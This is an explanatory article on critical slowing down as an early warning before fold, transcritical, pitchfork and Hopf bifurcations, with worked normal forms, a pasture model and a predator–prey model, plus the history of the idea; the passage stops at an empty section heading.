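# Which bifurcation types give advance warning: fold, Hopf, transcritical and pitchfork transitions compared

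## What is a bifurcation, and why would one give warning?

A bifurcation is a point at which a small, smooth change in conditions alters which states of a system are stable. The idea comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which are systems whose present state and surroundings determine how they change next. Examples include the buckling of a beam and the collapse of a fish stock under harvesting, and climate scientists suspect that some ocean currents could shut down in this way. Models of a lake or a climate are rarely accurate enough to show where the bifurcation lies. As many systems approach one, however, they recover more slowly from small disturbances, and their random fluctuations become larger and last longer. An early-warning signal is a statistic that should detect these changes before the system reaches the bifurcation.

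Textbooks usually begin with the fold, transcritical, pitchfork and Hopf bifurcations, which differ in what the system does after it loses stability. The slowing beforehand has the same cause in all four, so one derivation mostly covers them.

### A ruler and a ball

A plastic ruler standing upright on a table stays straight when someone presses lightly on its top end, and it springs back from a sideways flick to its middle. Under a heavier load it still stands straight, but it takes longer to recover from a flick. At a certain load the straight position becomes unstable, and the slightest touch makes the ruler bow.

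The state of this system, x, is the sideways displacement of the ruler's middle. The load is the control parameter, r, the slowly changing condition that drives the system. Here r is measured from the buckling load, so it is negative before the ruler buckles and zero at the bifurcation, and the distance to the bifurcation is d = |r|. An equilibrium is a state the system stays in if nothing disturbs it, and it is stable if small disturbances die out. The straight ruler is an equilibrium at every load. It is stable below the buckling load and unstable above it, and this change in stability is the bifurcation.

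The usual picture is a ball in a valley, where the ball's position represents the system's state and the valley floor represents the stable equilibrium. The ball has no momentum, so it rolls back to the bottom as though through honey, without overshooting. Raising the control parameter makes the sides near the bottom gentler, so a ball displaced by the same distance takes longer to return. At the bifurcation, the floor has no curvature, and the pull that used to grow in proportion to the displacement is gone.

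### The recovery time

Suppose the state changes according to

dx/dt = f(x, r).

An equilibrium x* is a value at which f(x*, r) = 0. Displace the system from it by a small amount η. For small η only the slope of f at the equilibrium matters, and the equation reduces to

dη/dt = λη, where λ is the slope ∂f/∂x at x*.

The solution is η(t) = η(0)e^(λt). If λ is negative, the disturbance shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, over each interval of length 1/|λ|, called the recovery time. The recovery rate is |λ|. *Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points* (Le Penru, Bury and colleagues, 2025) relates λ to the shape of the valley holding the ball. If V is the height of the valley, so that f is minus the slope of V, then the curvature at the bottom equals −λ, so a small |λ| means a shallow valley.

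The number λ is the leading eigenvalue, the one with the largest real part. A system with one variable has only one eigenvalue, but a system with many variables has several, one for each independent way it can be displaced from equilibrium. The leading eigenvalue belongs to the disturbance that fades most slowly. Near a bifurcation of the kind considered here, that disturbance dominates, and the centre manifold theorem allows a few variables to describe the whole system. If λ is complex, the disturbance oscillates as it fades, and only the real part of λ sets the recovery rate. The formulas below are for a real λ.

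Van Nes and Scheffer (2007) explain in *Technical Explanation of Slowing Down of Recovery Rates* why λ should go to zero at a bifurcation. Small disturbances shrink on the side where the equilibrium is stable and grow on the side where it is unstable. At the bifurcation they do neither, so the recovery rate is zero, and if the rate varies continuously, it must already be small shortly before. The argument also holds at a fold, where no equilibrium remains on the far side, because the stable equilibrium merges with an unstable one and λ passes through zero along the curve that joins them.

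*Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a 2009 review by Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, uses the equation dx/dt = c(x − a)(x − b), with c positive and b larger than a. It has a stable equilibrium at a and an unstable one at b, and the slope at a is λ = −c(b − a). With c = 1, moving the equilibria from 2 units apart to 0.5 lengthens the recovery time, 1/|λ|, from 0.5 to 2. When they meet, the recovery rate is zero. According to the review, the recovery rate in more realistic models need not fall in a straight line as the bifurcation approaches, but it still falls steadily. This lengthening of recovery as the real part of λ approaches zero is called critical slowing down.

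### Random kicks

The direct test is to push the system and time its return, and nobody can do that to an ocean current. Weather and accident push it all the time, however, and the record of its fluctuations contains the same information. Add the pushes to the equation:

dη/dt = λη + σξ(t).

Here ξ(t) is white noise, random kicks that average zero and are independent from one instant to the next, and σ is their strength. The result is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process.

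The variance follows by adding up old kicks. A kick that struck a time s ago has since shrunk by the factor e^(λs), so its contribution to the variance has shrunk by the square of that, e^(2λs). Because the kicks are independent, their contributions simply add. Summing σ²e^(2λs) over the whole past gives

variance = σ²/(2|λ|).

The autocorrelation is quicker still. After a further time Δt, the part of the present displacement that remains is e^(λΔt)η(t), and everything else comes from new kicks unrelated to it. The correlation between one measurement and the next, the lag-1 autocorrelation, is therefore

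autocorrelation = e^(λΔt).

The table below shows the results for measurements one time unit apart (Δt = 1). The last row is a step closer to the bifurcation.

| λ | Recovery time | Variance | Standard deviation | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.5σ² | 0.71σ | 0.37 |
| −0.1 | 10 | 5σ² | 2.2σ | 0.90 |
| −0.01 | 100 | 50σ² | 7.1σ | 0.99 |

Variance grows tenfold at each step without limit, while autocorrelation cannot exceed 1 and so rises mostly in the early steps. Autocorrelation also depends on the time between measurements. With measurements 10 units apart, the first two values would be practically zero and 0.37. With measurements 0.1 units apart, they would be 0.90 and 0.99, a difference that could easily go unnoticed in a short record.

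The variance depends on the strength of the noise, σ, but the autocorrelation does not. If the kicks double in strength while the valley keeps its shape, the variance quadruples and the autocorrelation stays the same. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) mention this in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* as a reason why researchers often record both.

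Scheffer and colleagues instead write the variance as σ²/(1 − α²), with α = e^(λΔt). Their σ is the size of a single kick that the system receives once per interval Δt, rather than the strength of continuous noise. This variance also goes to infinity as λ goes to zero, but with Δt = 1 it rises less than fivefold between λ = −1 and λ = −0.1, from about 1.16σ² to 5.5σ².

The same review simulates a fish or game population under harvesting, once far from collapse and once close to it. The correlation between successive states rises from 0.76 to 0.90, and the standard deviation from 0.016 to 0.091. Both increase, as theory predicts, but the sizes of the increases fit less well. With constant noise, the rise in correlation implies a recovery rate 2.6 times smaller and hence a standard deviation about 1.6 times larger, but the simulated standard deviation grew more than fivefold. In practice, researchers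 mostly look for an upward trend rather than the exact changes the formulas predict.

### What the derivation assumes

The control parameter has to change slowly compared with the recovery, because the variance formula describes fluctuations that have had time to settle. Kuehn (2011), in *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions*, represents this slow change by giving the parameter its own equation, dr/dt = ε, with ε much smaller than 1, so the state moves fast while the conditions drift. But for any fixed ε, the parameter no longer changes slowly compared with the recovery once it is close enough to the crossing, because the recovery time grows without limit as r approaches zero while the time left runs out. The fluctuations then lag behind the formula, and the variance never reaches the infinite value the formula gives at r = 0.

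The theory also assumes that the noise is additive, meaning that the size of the kicks does not depend on the state, and small enough to keep the ball near the valley floor, where the straight-line approximation holds. The noise strength should also stay constant over the record. Kuehn explicitly lists small noise as a premise, and Dakos and colleagues note that strong randomness violates the requirement of small deviations behind slowing-based signals.

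Advance warning also requires λ to approach zero. A storm can push a system out of an equilibrium that is as stable as ever, and conditions can change too quickly for the system to keep up with an equilibrium that never loses stability. Recovery from small disturbances need not slow before either event.

Last, there must be enough data. The usual procedure slides a window along the record, computes the variance and autocorrelation inside it, and tests whether they trend upward, usually with Kendall's τ, a rank statistic that runs from −1 for a steady fall to +1 for a steady rise. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, put the minimum at 30 to 50 observations per window and cite half the record as a starting window length. Measurements must also be frequent enough to resolve the recovery itself. Slowing makes the estimates less reliable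 near the threshold, where they matter most, because successive measurements become more correlated. By the standard correction for correlated samples, fifty measurements at Δt = 1 are equivalent to about 38 independent ones for estimating the variance when λ = −1, but only about five when λ = −0.1.

### What the slowing leaves open

Everything above depends only on the curvature at the bottom of the valley. The derivation kept the slope of f and dropped the higher-order terms, which determine where the ball goes next. As Le Penru and colleagues explain, keeping only the slope gives a single valley shaped like a parabola. The next term adds a ridge on one side, and a landscape with two valleys needs at least the term after that. Two systems with the same λ and the same noise therefore produce the same variance and autocorrelation, even if one is about to shift slightly and the other to collapse.

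The ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished engineering resilience, the speed of return after a disturbance, from ecological resilience, the size of disturbance a system can absorb without moving to another state. In the picture of the ball, engineering resilience corresponds to the curvature of the floor and ecological resilience to the distance to the ridge. Slowing measures the curvature. The curvature and the distance shrink in exact proportion in the two-equilibrium equation above, and they shrink together in many models, but the linear derivation does not guarantee this.

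van Nes and Scheffer accordingly expect slowing wherever an equilibrium changes its stability, whether or not a jump follows, and even near thresholds where a system merely becomes more sensitive to its conditions. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, separate three things that discussions often run together: abrupt shifts, bifurcations and critical slowing down. Each can occur without the others. The best-known examples come from the region where all three overlap, which makes the link look tighter than it is. Terminology adds to the trouble. Scheffer and colleagues use "critical transition" for fundamental shifts at bifurcations generally, including the onset of cycles, while Kuehn reserves it for cases in which the state leaves its slow path and moves off rapidly.

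### From magnets to lakes

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré introduced the idea of a bifurcation while studying the shapes a rotating mass of fluid can take under its own gravity. The idea of slowing down came from physicists studying phase changes, who found in the 1950s that certain properties of matter relax ever more slowly near the critical point. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes credit Léon Van Hove with first identifying the effect near the Curie point, the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism, and Landau and Khalatnikov with putting it into equations.

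Those changes were continuous, with the magnetism fading to zero without a jump. The collapses that worry ecologists look more like boiling. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes reconcile the two by comparing the fold to the limit beyond which an overheated liquid can no longer stay liquid. Slowing also occurs at that limit, although the change that follows is abrupt.

Catastrophe theory, a popular attempt in the 1970s to classify sudden changes, had its own warning signs, and Kefi (2013) traces the phrase "catastrophe flags" to Gilmore in 1981. The theory fell out of use after severe criticism of its methods. In 1984 the German ecologist Christian Wissel applied the idea of slowing down, taken from physics, to ordinary differential equations near a threshold. He proved that the recovery rate falls to zero at the threshold, but few people noticed his work.

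According to Quanta Magazine's *Nature's Critical Warning System* (2015), the revival began in 2003 at a restaurant in Tobago, where Holling was reminiscing about a model of insect outbreaks in forests that he and two collaborators had published in 1978. He had never understood why insect numbers in the model varied more and more from place to place before an outbreak. William Brock, a mathematical economist, explained critical slowing down, and the lake ecologist Stephen Carpenter saw at once that it could serve as a warning. *Rising variance* (Carpenter and Brock, 2006) proposed this use, with lake models as the example.

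Climate scientists were reaching the same result for autocorrelation. Held and Kleinen (2004), in *Detection of climate system bifurcations by degenerate fingerprinting*, argued that a system's smallest decay rate is most directly linked to its distance from a threshold, and tested the idea on a simulated Atlantic overturning circulation. Livina and Lenton (2007), in *A modified method for detecting incipient bifurcations in a dynamical system*, adapted the estimate to climate records, which have long-range correlations in time. In 2008, Vasilis Dakos and collaborators reported slowing before many abrupt shifts in the Earth's past climate, including the ends of ice ages.

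Scheffer and colleagues brought this work together in 2009, when controlled experiments with lasers and neurons had shown the slowing but most other evidence came from simple models. According to *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), researchers in the foundational studies looked for the patterns of one type of bifurcation, the fold, often without stating that they had assumed it.

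## What happens at a fold, a transcritical, a pitchfork and a Hopf bifurcation?

The linear approximation drops the terms that determine what a system does after it loses stability. Close to the bifurcation, only the largest of these terms matter. Keeping them gives the normal form, the simplest equation that reproduces the behaviour near a given type of bifurcation.

Near a fold, the equilibria lie about √|r| from the point where they meet. If r is −0.0001, x is about 0.01, so the terms r and x² both have size 0.0001, while rx and x³ are a hundred times smaller. Rosales (2004) shows in the lecture notes *Bifurcations* that these smaller terms can be left out because, in a small enough neighbourhood, a smooth change of coordinates turns any system with a fold into the fold's normal form. He derives the normal forms of the transcritical and the pitchfork in a similar way. A normal form holds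 only near the bifurcation, so it can show that a system must leave that region but not where it will stop.

In each normal form below, the equilibria are the zeros of the right-hand side, and those with a negative slope are stable.

### The fold

The normal form is

dx/dt = r + x².

When r is negative there are two equilibria, at x = −√d and x = +√d, where d = |r|. The slope of r + x² is 2x, so the lower equilibrium is stable and the upper one unstable. This is the two-equilibrium equation dx/dt = c(x − a)(x − b) from the previous section, with c = 1 and the equilibria symmetric around zero. As r rises they approach each other, and at r = 0 they merge into a single equilibrium that attracts x from below and repels it above. When r is positive, r + x² is positive everywhere, so no equilibrium remains and x grows without limit.

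A system just past a fold can look stable for a long time, because x moves slowly near x = 0, where the equilibria used to be. The time x needs to travel the whole line is the integral of 1/(r + x²), which is π/√r. That is 31 time units at r = 0.01 and 314 at r = 0.0001, nearly all of them spent close to x = 0.

Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues work through an ecological example, a classic overgrazing model, in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions* (2013):

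dV/dt = V(1 − V/K) − cV²/(V² + 1).

Here V is the biomass of the vegetation, K the biomass it reaches without grazing, and c the maximum grazing rate, which is the control parameter. Apart from bare ground, which is always unstable in this model, the equilibria satisfy c = (1 − V/K)(V + 1/V). With K = 10, the curve of c against V has two folds, where V³ − 5V² + 5 = 0. One is a peak at V = 4.78 and c = 2.60, and the other is a trough at V = 1.14 and c = 1.79.

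As the grazing rate rises from 1 to 2.60, biomass falls gradually from 8.89 to 4.78. Beyond the fold at 2.60, the upper equilibrium disappears and biomass drops to 0.44. Lowering the grazing rate to 2.59 does not restore the pasture, because the low state is still stable there. The rate has to fall below 1.79, 31 per cent less than at the first fold, before the low state disappears at the other fold and biomass jumps from 1.14 to 7.72. This difference between the grazing rates at which the pasture collapses and recovers is called hysteresis.

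Between the two folds, the state depends on history. At c = 2 the equilibria are 4 − √11 ≈ 0.68, 2 and 4 + √11 ≈ 7.32, and the middle one is unstable. A pasture with slightly more than 2 units of vegetation grows back to 7.32, and one with slightly less shrinks to 0.68.

The jump comes from a feedback in the grazing term. The loss per unit of biomass is cV/(V² + 1), which rises from 0.10c at V = 10 to 0.20c at V = 4.78 and 0.50c at V = 1. The animals' appetite saturates, so a thinner pasture loses a larger share of its plants to grazing. Thinning also reduces crowding, which helps the remaining plants grow, but the pasture collapses once the extra losses outweigh this gain.

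The curve of c against V has a peak and a trough, which are the two folds, only if K exceeds 3√3, about 5.20. At that value the folds merge into a single point, called a cusp, at c = 1.54 and V = 1.73. With K = 2, the same grazing thins the pasture smoothly, without a bifurcation. Kéfi and colleagues use K = 10, 5.2 and 2 to produce an abrupt collapse, a steep but continuous decline and a gradual decline from the same model.

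### The transcritical

The normal form is

dx/dt = rx − x².

The equilibria are x = 0 and x = r, and the slope, r − 2x, equals r at x = 0 and −r at x = r. Before the bifurcation (r < 0), x = 0 is stable and x = r is unstable. The two equilibria meet at r = 0 and exchange stability, so after the bifurcation (r > 0), x = 0 is unstable and x = r is stable.

If grazers instead take the same share of the plants at every density, the grazing term becomes cV and the pasture model becomes

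dV/dt = V(1 − V/10) − cV.

The model's equilibria are bare ground, V = 0, and V = 10(1 − c). The vegetation falls from 5 at c = 0.5 to 1 at c = 0.9 and 0.1 at c = 0.99. It reaches zero at c = 1 without a jump, and bare ground is the stable state at any higher grazing rate. (Kéfi and colleagues print a range of 1 to 2 for c in this model, presumably a misprint, because with their growth rate of 1 the vegetation is already extinct at c = 1.) If grazing falls back below 1 and a few plants have survived, the vegetation regrows to the same equilibrium values, so the model has no hysteresis, although regrowth from very few plants takes time.

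Substituting x = V/10 and r = 1 − c turns this model into exactly the normal form, except that r falls through zero instead of rising. The direction does not matter, because measuring the state from the other equilibrium, as x − r, and reversing the sign of r gives the same equation. A transcritical bifurcation therefore looks the same from either side.

Researchers disagree on whether a transcritical bifurcation is abrupt. Kéfi and colleagues call it non-catastrophic. Kuehn proves that it is a critical transition in his sense, because a state slightly below zero at r = 0 obeys dx/dt = −x² and goes to minus infinity. He measures the distance from each bifurcation point to the next attractor, a state or cycle that nearby states move towards. In the normal forms of the fold and of the subcritical types described below, this distance is always infinite. At the transcritical it ranges from zero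 to infinity, depending on the side on which the system leaves. Biomass cannot be negative, so a pasture can leave only on the positive side, where the change is small. If a state can take both signs, a random disturbance may determine whether it changes slightly or runs away.

### The pitchfork

The normal form is

dx/dt = rx − x³.

Zero is always an equilibrium, with slope r, so it is stable before the bifurcation and unstable afterwards. When r is positive, there are two more equilibria, at x = +√r and x = −√r. The slope there is r − 3x² = −2r, so both are stable. The system settles on one of them, and the equation is symmetric about zero.

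The ruler from the previous section can be reduced to this equation. Replace it with two stiff halves joined at the middle by a springy hinge, so that all the bending happens there, and let θ be the angle by which each half tilts from the vertical. The spring pushes θ back towards zero, and the load pushes it outwards in proportion to sin θ. If friction is strong enough to prevent any swinging, then in suitable units

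dθ/dt = −θ + p sin θ,

where p is the load divided by the buckling load. For small angles the right-hand side is approximately (p − 1)θ − pθ³/6, which is the pitchfork with r = p − 1. At a load 1 per cent above the threshold, each half tilts by 14 degrees, and the middle of a 30 cm ruler moves 3.6 cm sideways. At 4 per cent above, the tilt is 28 degrees. Four times the excess load gives about twice the angle, as the square root predicts. The angle grows from zero without a jump, but it grows so steeply at first that an observer who changes the load in coarse steps would see one.

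A pitchfork of this kind is supercritical, which means that the new state grows continuously from the old one. If the cubic term has the opposite sign, the pitchfork is subcritical:

dx/dt = rx + x³.

The extra equilibria now exist before the bifurcation, at ±√d, and are unstable. They mark the edges of the region from which the system returns to zero. This region shrinks as r approaches zero and closes at r = 0, after which no stable state lies nearby. Only higher-order terms can then stop the system. If the next term is −x⁵, there are distant stable states with x² = (1 + √(1 + 4r))/2, and the system jumps from zero to x = ±1 at r = 0. When r goes back down, the system stays on the outer branch until that branch ends in a fold at r = −0.25 and |x| = 0.71, then drops back to zero. A subcritical pitchfork that jumps to a new state in this way therefore has folds nearby.

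Venturi's *Bifurcations in nonlinear dynamical systems* gives a physical example of a supercritical pitchfork. A fluid at rest in a square box, heated from below and cooled from above, starts to circulate in a single roll once the temperature difference is large enough. The box is symmetrical, so the roll can turn clockwise or anticlockwise.

### The Hopf

At the fold, transcritical and pitchfork, a single real eigenvalue passes through zero. At a Hopf bifurcation a pair of complex eigenvalues crosses the imaginary axis together, so the system needs at least two variables. The normal form is simplest in polar coordinates, where ρ is the distance from the equilibrium and φ the angle around it:

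dρ/dt = rρ − ρ³, dφ/dt = ω.

The equation for ρ has the same form as the pitchfork, restricted to positive values, while the system rotates at frequency ω. Before the bifurcation, a disturbance spirals in to the equilibrium. Afterwards, it spirals out to a circle of radius √r, and a system that starts outside the circle spirals in to it. This isolated closed path is called a limit cycle. In this supercritical form, the oscillation starts with zero amplitude but nonzero frequency. Venturi's example is water or air flowing past a cylinder. The wake is steady until the Reynolds number, which compares inertia with viscosity, reaches 47, and then it sheds vortices periodically.

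In the subcritical form, dρ/dt = rρ + ρ³, an unstable cycle of radius √d surrounds the equilibrium before the bifurcation and shrinks as r rises. When the cycle reaches zero radius, the system spirals away to a distant state, often a large oscillation. With an added −ρ⁵ term, the system jumps to an oscillation of amplitude 1 at r = 0 and returns to equilibrium at r = −0.25, the same values as in the subcritical pitchfork.

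A predator–prey model that Kéfi and colleagues use, the Rosenzweig–MacArthur model, contains both a transcritical and a Hopf bifurcation. With their parameters the equations for the resource R and its consumer C are

dR/dt = 0.5R(1 − R/K) − 0.4CR/(R + 0.6)
dC/dt = 0.24CR/(R + 0.6) − 0.15C.

The control parameter is K, the amount of resource the environment can support. The consumers break even when 0.24R/(R + 0.6) = 0.15, which gives R = 1. If K is below 1, the resource stays below this level and the consumers die out. A transcritical bifurcation occurs at K = 1, above which the consumers can persist. As K increases further, R stays at 1 at equilibrium and only the consumers increase, with C = 2(1 − 1/K). C is 0.18 at K = 1.1 and 1 at K = 2.

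The two eigenvalues at this equilibrium sum to 0.3125 − 0.8125/K. From K of about 1.58 they are complex, so disturbances oscillate as they fade, and their shared real part is half that sum. The real part reaches zero at K = 2.6, where the equilibrium loses stability to a cycle with an initial period of about 48 time units. The equilibrium is destabilised much as in the pasture. Each consumer's intake saturates, so when the resource becomes more abundant, consumers remove a smaller fraction of it and it can grow further. Crowding of the resource normally limits this feedback, and raising K weakens the crowding.

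### Safe, explosive and dangerous

J. M. T. Thompson and H. B. Stewart classified bifurcations by their consequences as safe, explosive or dangerous, a scheme summarised in *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (Thompson and Sieber, 2010). At a safe bifurcation, a new state grows continuously from the old one, and the system retraces its path when the control parameter is reversed. At a dangerous bifurcation, the current state suddenly disappears or becomes unstable, and the system jumps to another state and stays there even when the parameter is reversed. Which state it jumps to can depend on small details. Explosive bifurcations are intermediate between the two and produce no hysteresis. The table places the four types and their variants in this scheme.

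| Type | Change | Old equilibrium afterwards | Where the system goes | When r goes back | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | abrupt | gone | a distant state | hysteresis | dangerous |
| Transcritical, state cannot change sign | continuous | unstable | the other equilibrium, close by | retraces its path | safe |
| Transcritical, state can change sign | continuous or abrupt | unstable | close by or far away | depends on the side | safe or dangerous |
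| Supercritical pitchfork | continuous | unstable | one of two mirror-image equilibria | retraces its path | safe |
| Subcritical pitchfork | abrupt | unstable | a distant state | hysteresis | dangerous |
| Supercritical Hopf | continuous | unstable | a small oscillation | retraces its path | safe |
| Subcritical Hopf | abrupt | unstable | a distant state, often a large oscillation | hysteresis | dangerous |

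The supercritical pitchfork does not fit perfectly among the safe bifurcations. Thompson and Sieber describe these as having a single outcome even under small noise, but a buckling ruler can bend left or right. The size of the change is predictable, but the direction is not.

None of the bifurcations in the table is explosive. *Early warning signals of complex critical transitions in deterministic dynamics* (Evers, Borsboom and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from chaotic systems, such as the interior crisis, in which a chaotic attractor suddenly expands. A fold can behave similarly if it sits on a closed loop. For an angle θ with dθ/dt = r + 1 − cos θ, a stable and an unstable equilibrium exist when r is slightly negative, and they meet in an ordinary fold at r = 0. When r is positive, θ runs around the circle, returning to its old position every 44 time units at r = 0.01. This change is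 abrupt and large, but it has no hysteresis, because θ stops where it was before when r turns negative again. A fold therefore implies hysteresis only when the system moves to a separate attractor, as the pasture does.

The second-to-last column also needs a practical caveat. At every type except the fold, the old equilibrium still exists after r passes zero but is unstable, and a system very close to it can stay there for a while. Kuehn reviews results showing that a slowly drifting parameter produces such a delay at Hopf, pitchfork and transcritical points. An experimenter who sweeps the parameter up and then down may therefore find a gap between the two thresholds even at a safe bifurcation. This gap shrinks as the sweep slows down, whereas true hysteresis leaves a gap at any speed.

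Terminology varies between fields. Kéfi and colleagues reserve "catastrophic shift" for a fold with alternative stable states. They trace the word to René Thom's catastrophe theory, where it refers to abruptness and implies no harm, so the pasture's recovery at c = 1.79 is a catastrophic shift just as its collapse is. According to *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019), ecologists reserve "critical transition" for dangerous bifurcations and call the change at a safe or explosive one a "regime shift". Many authors use these terms more loosely, so what a change is called is only weak evidence of its type.

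### Why the fold is generic

A property is generic if almost all systems have it and small changes to their equations do not destroy it. Kuehn notes that the fold and the Hopf are the only generic bifurcations of equilibria with one control parameter. The transcritical and the pitchfork occur only in systems with some special structure.

A fold requires fewer equations to hold than a transcritical or a pitchfork. In a system with one variable, a bifurcation requires f = 0 and ∂f/∂x = 0 at the same point. These are two equations for two unknowns, x and r, so solutions are common, and a small change in f only moves them. Venturi's *Bifurcations of equilibria in one-dimensional dynamical systems* lists the conditions for each type. A fold needs only these two equations, provided that ∂f/∂r and ∂²f/∂x² are not zero. A transcritical also needs ∂f/∂r = 0, which makes three equations for two unknowns.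 A pitchfork needs ∂²f/∂x² = 0 as well, which makes four. The extra equations will not hold unless something about the system makes them hold.

A population without immigration cannot grow from nothing, so V = 0 remains an equilibrium whatever happens to the other parameters. With x standing for V, the equation then has the form f = x·G(x, r), and a bifurcation on the line x = 0 needs only G(0, r) = 0, one equation for one unknown. This is why Rosales can call the transcritical robust provided that a branch of equilibria persists through it, and why extinctions and invasions in ecological models so often take this form. The pitchfork depends instead on symmetry. If left and right are equivalent, f contains only odd powers of x, so it has no quadratic term. Rosales stresses that robustness is always relative to a class of allowed changes. The ruler's pitchfork survives any change that treats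 both sides alike, such as a stiffer material, but no other change.

A Hopf bifurcation needs no such special conditions. Its eigenvalues at the bifurcation are ±iω with ω ≠ 0, so the equilibrium moves smoothly when the equations change slightly. One real number, the real part of the pair, has to pass through zero as one parameter varies.

### What a small imperfection does

Adding a small constant h to the right-hand side of each normal form breaks any special structure it has. The fold equation becomes dx/dt = (r + h) + x², which only moves the collapse from r = 0 to r = −h.

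Adding a constant h to the transcritical normal form gives dx/dt = h + rx − x², whose equilibria are x = (r ± √(r² + 4h))/2. If h is positive, the square root never vanishes, so the two branches never meet and there is no bifurcation. If h is negative, there is no equilibrium while |r| is less than 2√|h|, and two folds, at r = ±2√|h|, replace the transcritical bifurcation.

Both cases occur in the pasture with proportional grazing. Suppose seeds blowing in from outside add 0.1 units of biomass per unit of time, 1 per cent of K. At c = 1, where the vegetation used to vanish, its biomass is now 1, and more grazing thins it further but never eliminates it. If somebody instead removes 0.1 units per unit of time, regardless of how much is left, the vegetation collapses from a biomass of 1 at c = 0.8. The gradual extinction has become a fold, at a grazing rate 20 per cent lower. A slight imperfection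 has a disproportionate effect because 2√|h| is much larger than |h| when h is small.

A supercritical pitchfork with an imperfection becomes dx/dt = h + rx − x³, which Kuehn analyses as the normal form of the cusp. If the ruler's hinge is slightly bent, so that each half rests one degree off the vertical when unloaded, each half tilts by 9.6 degrees at 90 per cent of the buckling load and by 27 degrees at the full load. The ruler always bows in the same direction, and its equilibrium stays stable as the load increases. A stable bow in the opposite direction appears at a fold once the load reaches 107 per cent of the buckling load, but the ruler reaches it only if somebody pushes it across.

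In the subcritical pitchfork the same imperfection is more serious. The state follows a path that ends in a fold before r reaches zero, at r = −3(h/2)^(2/3). For h = 0.01 that is r = −0.088, and for h = 0.001 it is −0.019, so making the imperfection ten times smaller reduces the fold's distance from r = 0 by a factor of less than five. A structure that buckles in this way can fail well below its calculated load because of flaws too small to notice.

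Kéfi and colleagues describe the pitchfork as very uncommon in ecology, and their own model shows how much it takes to produce one:

dV/dt = rV(1 − V/10)(V − 5) − 0.8V + 4.

Here r is a growth rate and the final 4 is immigration. Biomass V = 5 is an equilibrium at every r only because 4 = 0.8 × 5, and the dynamics are symmetric about V = 5 only because 5 is half of 10. With both conditions met, a pitchfork occurs at r = 0.32. If immigration is 4.1 instead of 4, biomass rises smoothly through r = 0.32 without a bifurcation as r increases, and a separate low state appears at a fold at r = 0.374.

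In the predator–prey model, the same imperfection removes the transcritical bifurcation but barely moves the Hopf. If 0.001 consumers arrive from outside per unit of time, less than a thousandth of the stock at the Hopf point, the consumer stock at K = 1 is 0.18 instead of zero, a level it reaches only at K = 1.1 without immigration, and the transcritical bifurcation disappears. The Hopf bifurcation moves from K = 2.60 to K = 2.58.

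If nothing is known about a system's symmetries or persistent states, a bifurcation in it is most plausibly a fold or a Hopf, and an abrupt one a fold or a subcritical Hopf. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* names these two as the generic dangerous bifurcations of equilibria. In gradient systems, the state always moves downhill on some landscape, so it cannot oscillate and a Hopf bifurcation is impossible. *Associative Memory and Generative Diffusion in the Zero-noise Limit* (Hess and Morris, 2025) cites a 1983 theorem by Palis and Takens that the fold is the only generic local bifurcation in one-parameter families of such systems. The theorem allows one other generic event, in which the paths between distant equilibria rearrange while every equilibrium keeps its stability. No eigenvalue goes to zero in that event, so there is no slowing down near the equilibria to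 warn of it.

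## Which types slow down beforehand, and how strongly?

All four types slow down before the bifurcation if the assumptions of the linear derivation hold, whether or not the change that follows is catastrophic. The recovery rate falls as the square root of the distance d to the bifurcation before a fold, and in proportion to d before a transcritical, pitchfork or Hopf bifurcation. Variance therefore rises less before a fold than before the other three.

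### The recovery rate in the normal forms

Before a fold the stable equilibrium is x = −√d, where the slope is 2x, so the variance formula σ²/(2|λ|) gives

λ = −2√d, variance = σ²/(4√d).

Before a transcritical or pitchfork bifurcation the stable equilibrium is x = 0, where the slope is r, so

λ = −d, variance = σ²/(2d).

Near a Hopf bifurcation, the eigenvalues are −d ± iω. The rotation moves each perturbation back and forth between the two variables without changing its size. If both variables receive independent noise of strength σ, each has variance σ²/(2d). The cubic terms do not affect these results because their slope at x = 0 is zero. A system therefore slows down just as much before a subcritical pitchfork or Hopf bifurcation, which ends in a jump, as before a supercritical one.

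The table gives the results for σ = 0.01 and measurements one time unit apart.

| Distance d | λ, fold | Variance, fold | Autocorrelation, fold | λ, other types | Variance, other types | Autocorrelation, transcritical and pitchfork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.000025 | 0.14 | −1 | 0.00005 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | −1 | 0.00005 | 0.37 | −0.25 | 0.0002 | 0.78 |
| 0.04 | −0.4 | 0.000125 | 0.67 | −0.04 | 0.00125 | 0.96 |
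| 0.01 | −0.2 | 0.00025 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.99 |

As the distance d to the bifurcation falls from 1 to 0.04, the variance increases by a factor of 5 before a fold and 25 before a Hopf, transcritical or pitchfork bifurcation. The rise is therefore weaker before the fold, the one type that always ends in a jump, and it also comes later. A system drifting steadily towards a fold covers three quarters of the distance before its recovery rate halves, compared with half the distance for the other types.

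The difference comes from whether the equilibrium moves. In the transcritical and pitchfork normal forms, the equilibrium stays at x = 0, and the curvature of the potential there decreases linearly as the parameter approaches its critical value. In the fold, the minimum and maximum of the potential move towards each other at an increasing rate, and the curvature at the minimum is proportional to the distance between them.

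The last column of the table leaves out the Hopf because its autocorrelation also depends on the rotation. The correlation between measurements Δt apart is e^(−dΔt)cos(ωΔt). As d shrinks, this rises towards 1 if Δt is short compared with the period, but falls towards −1 if Δt is half a period. Le Penru and colleagues therefore list the Hopf as an exception, where autocorrelation may rise or fall depending on the lag.

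Researchers still focus on the fold, as they did early on, which is the type whose warning signals rise the least. *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression* (2026) points out that very few studies look for warnings of a Hopf bifurcation.

### What depends on the units

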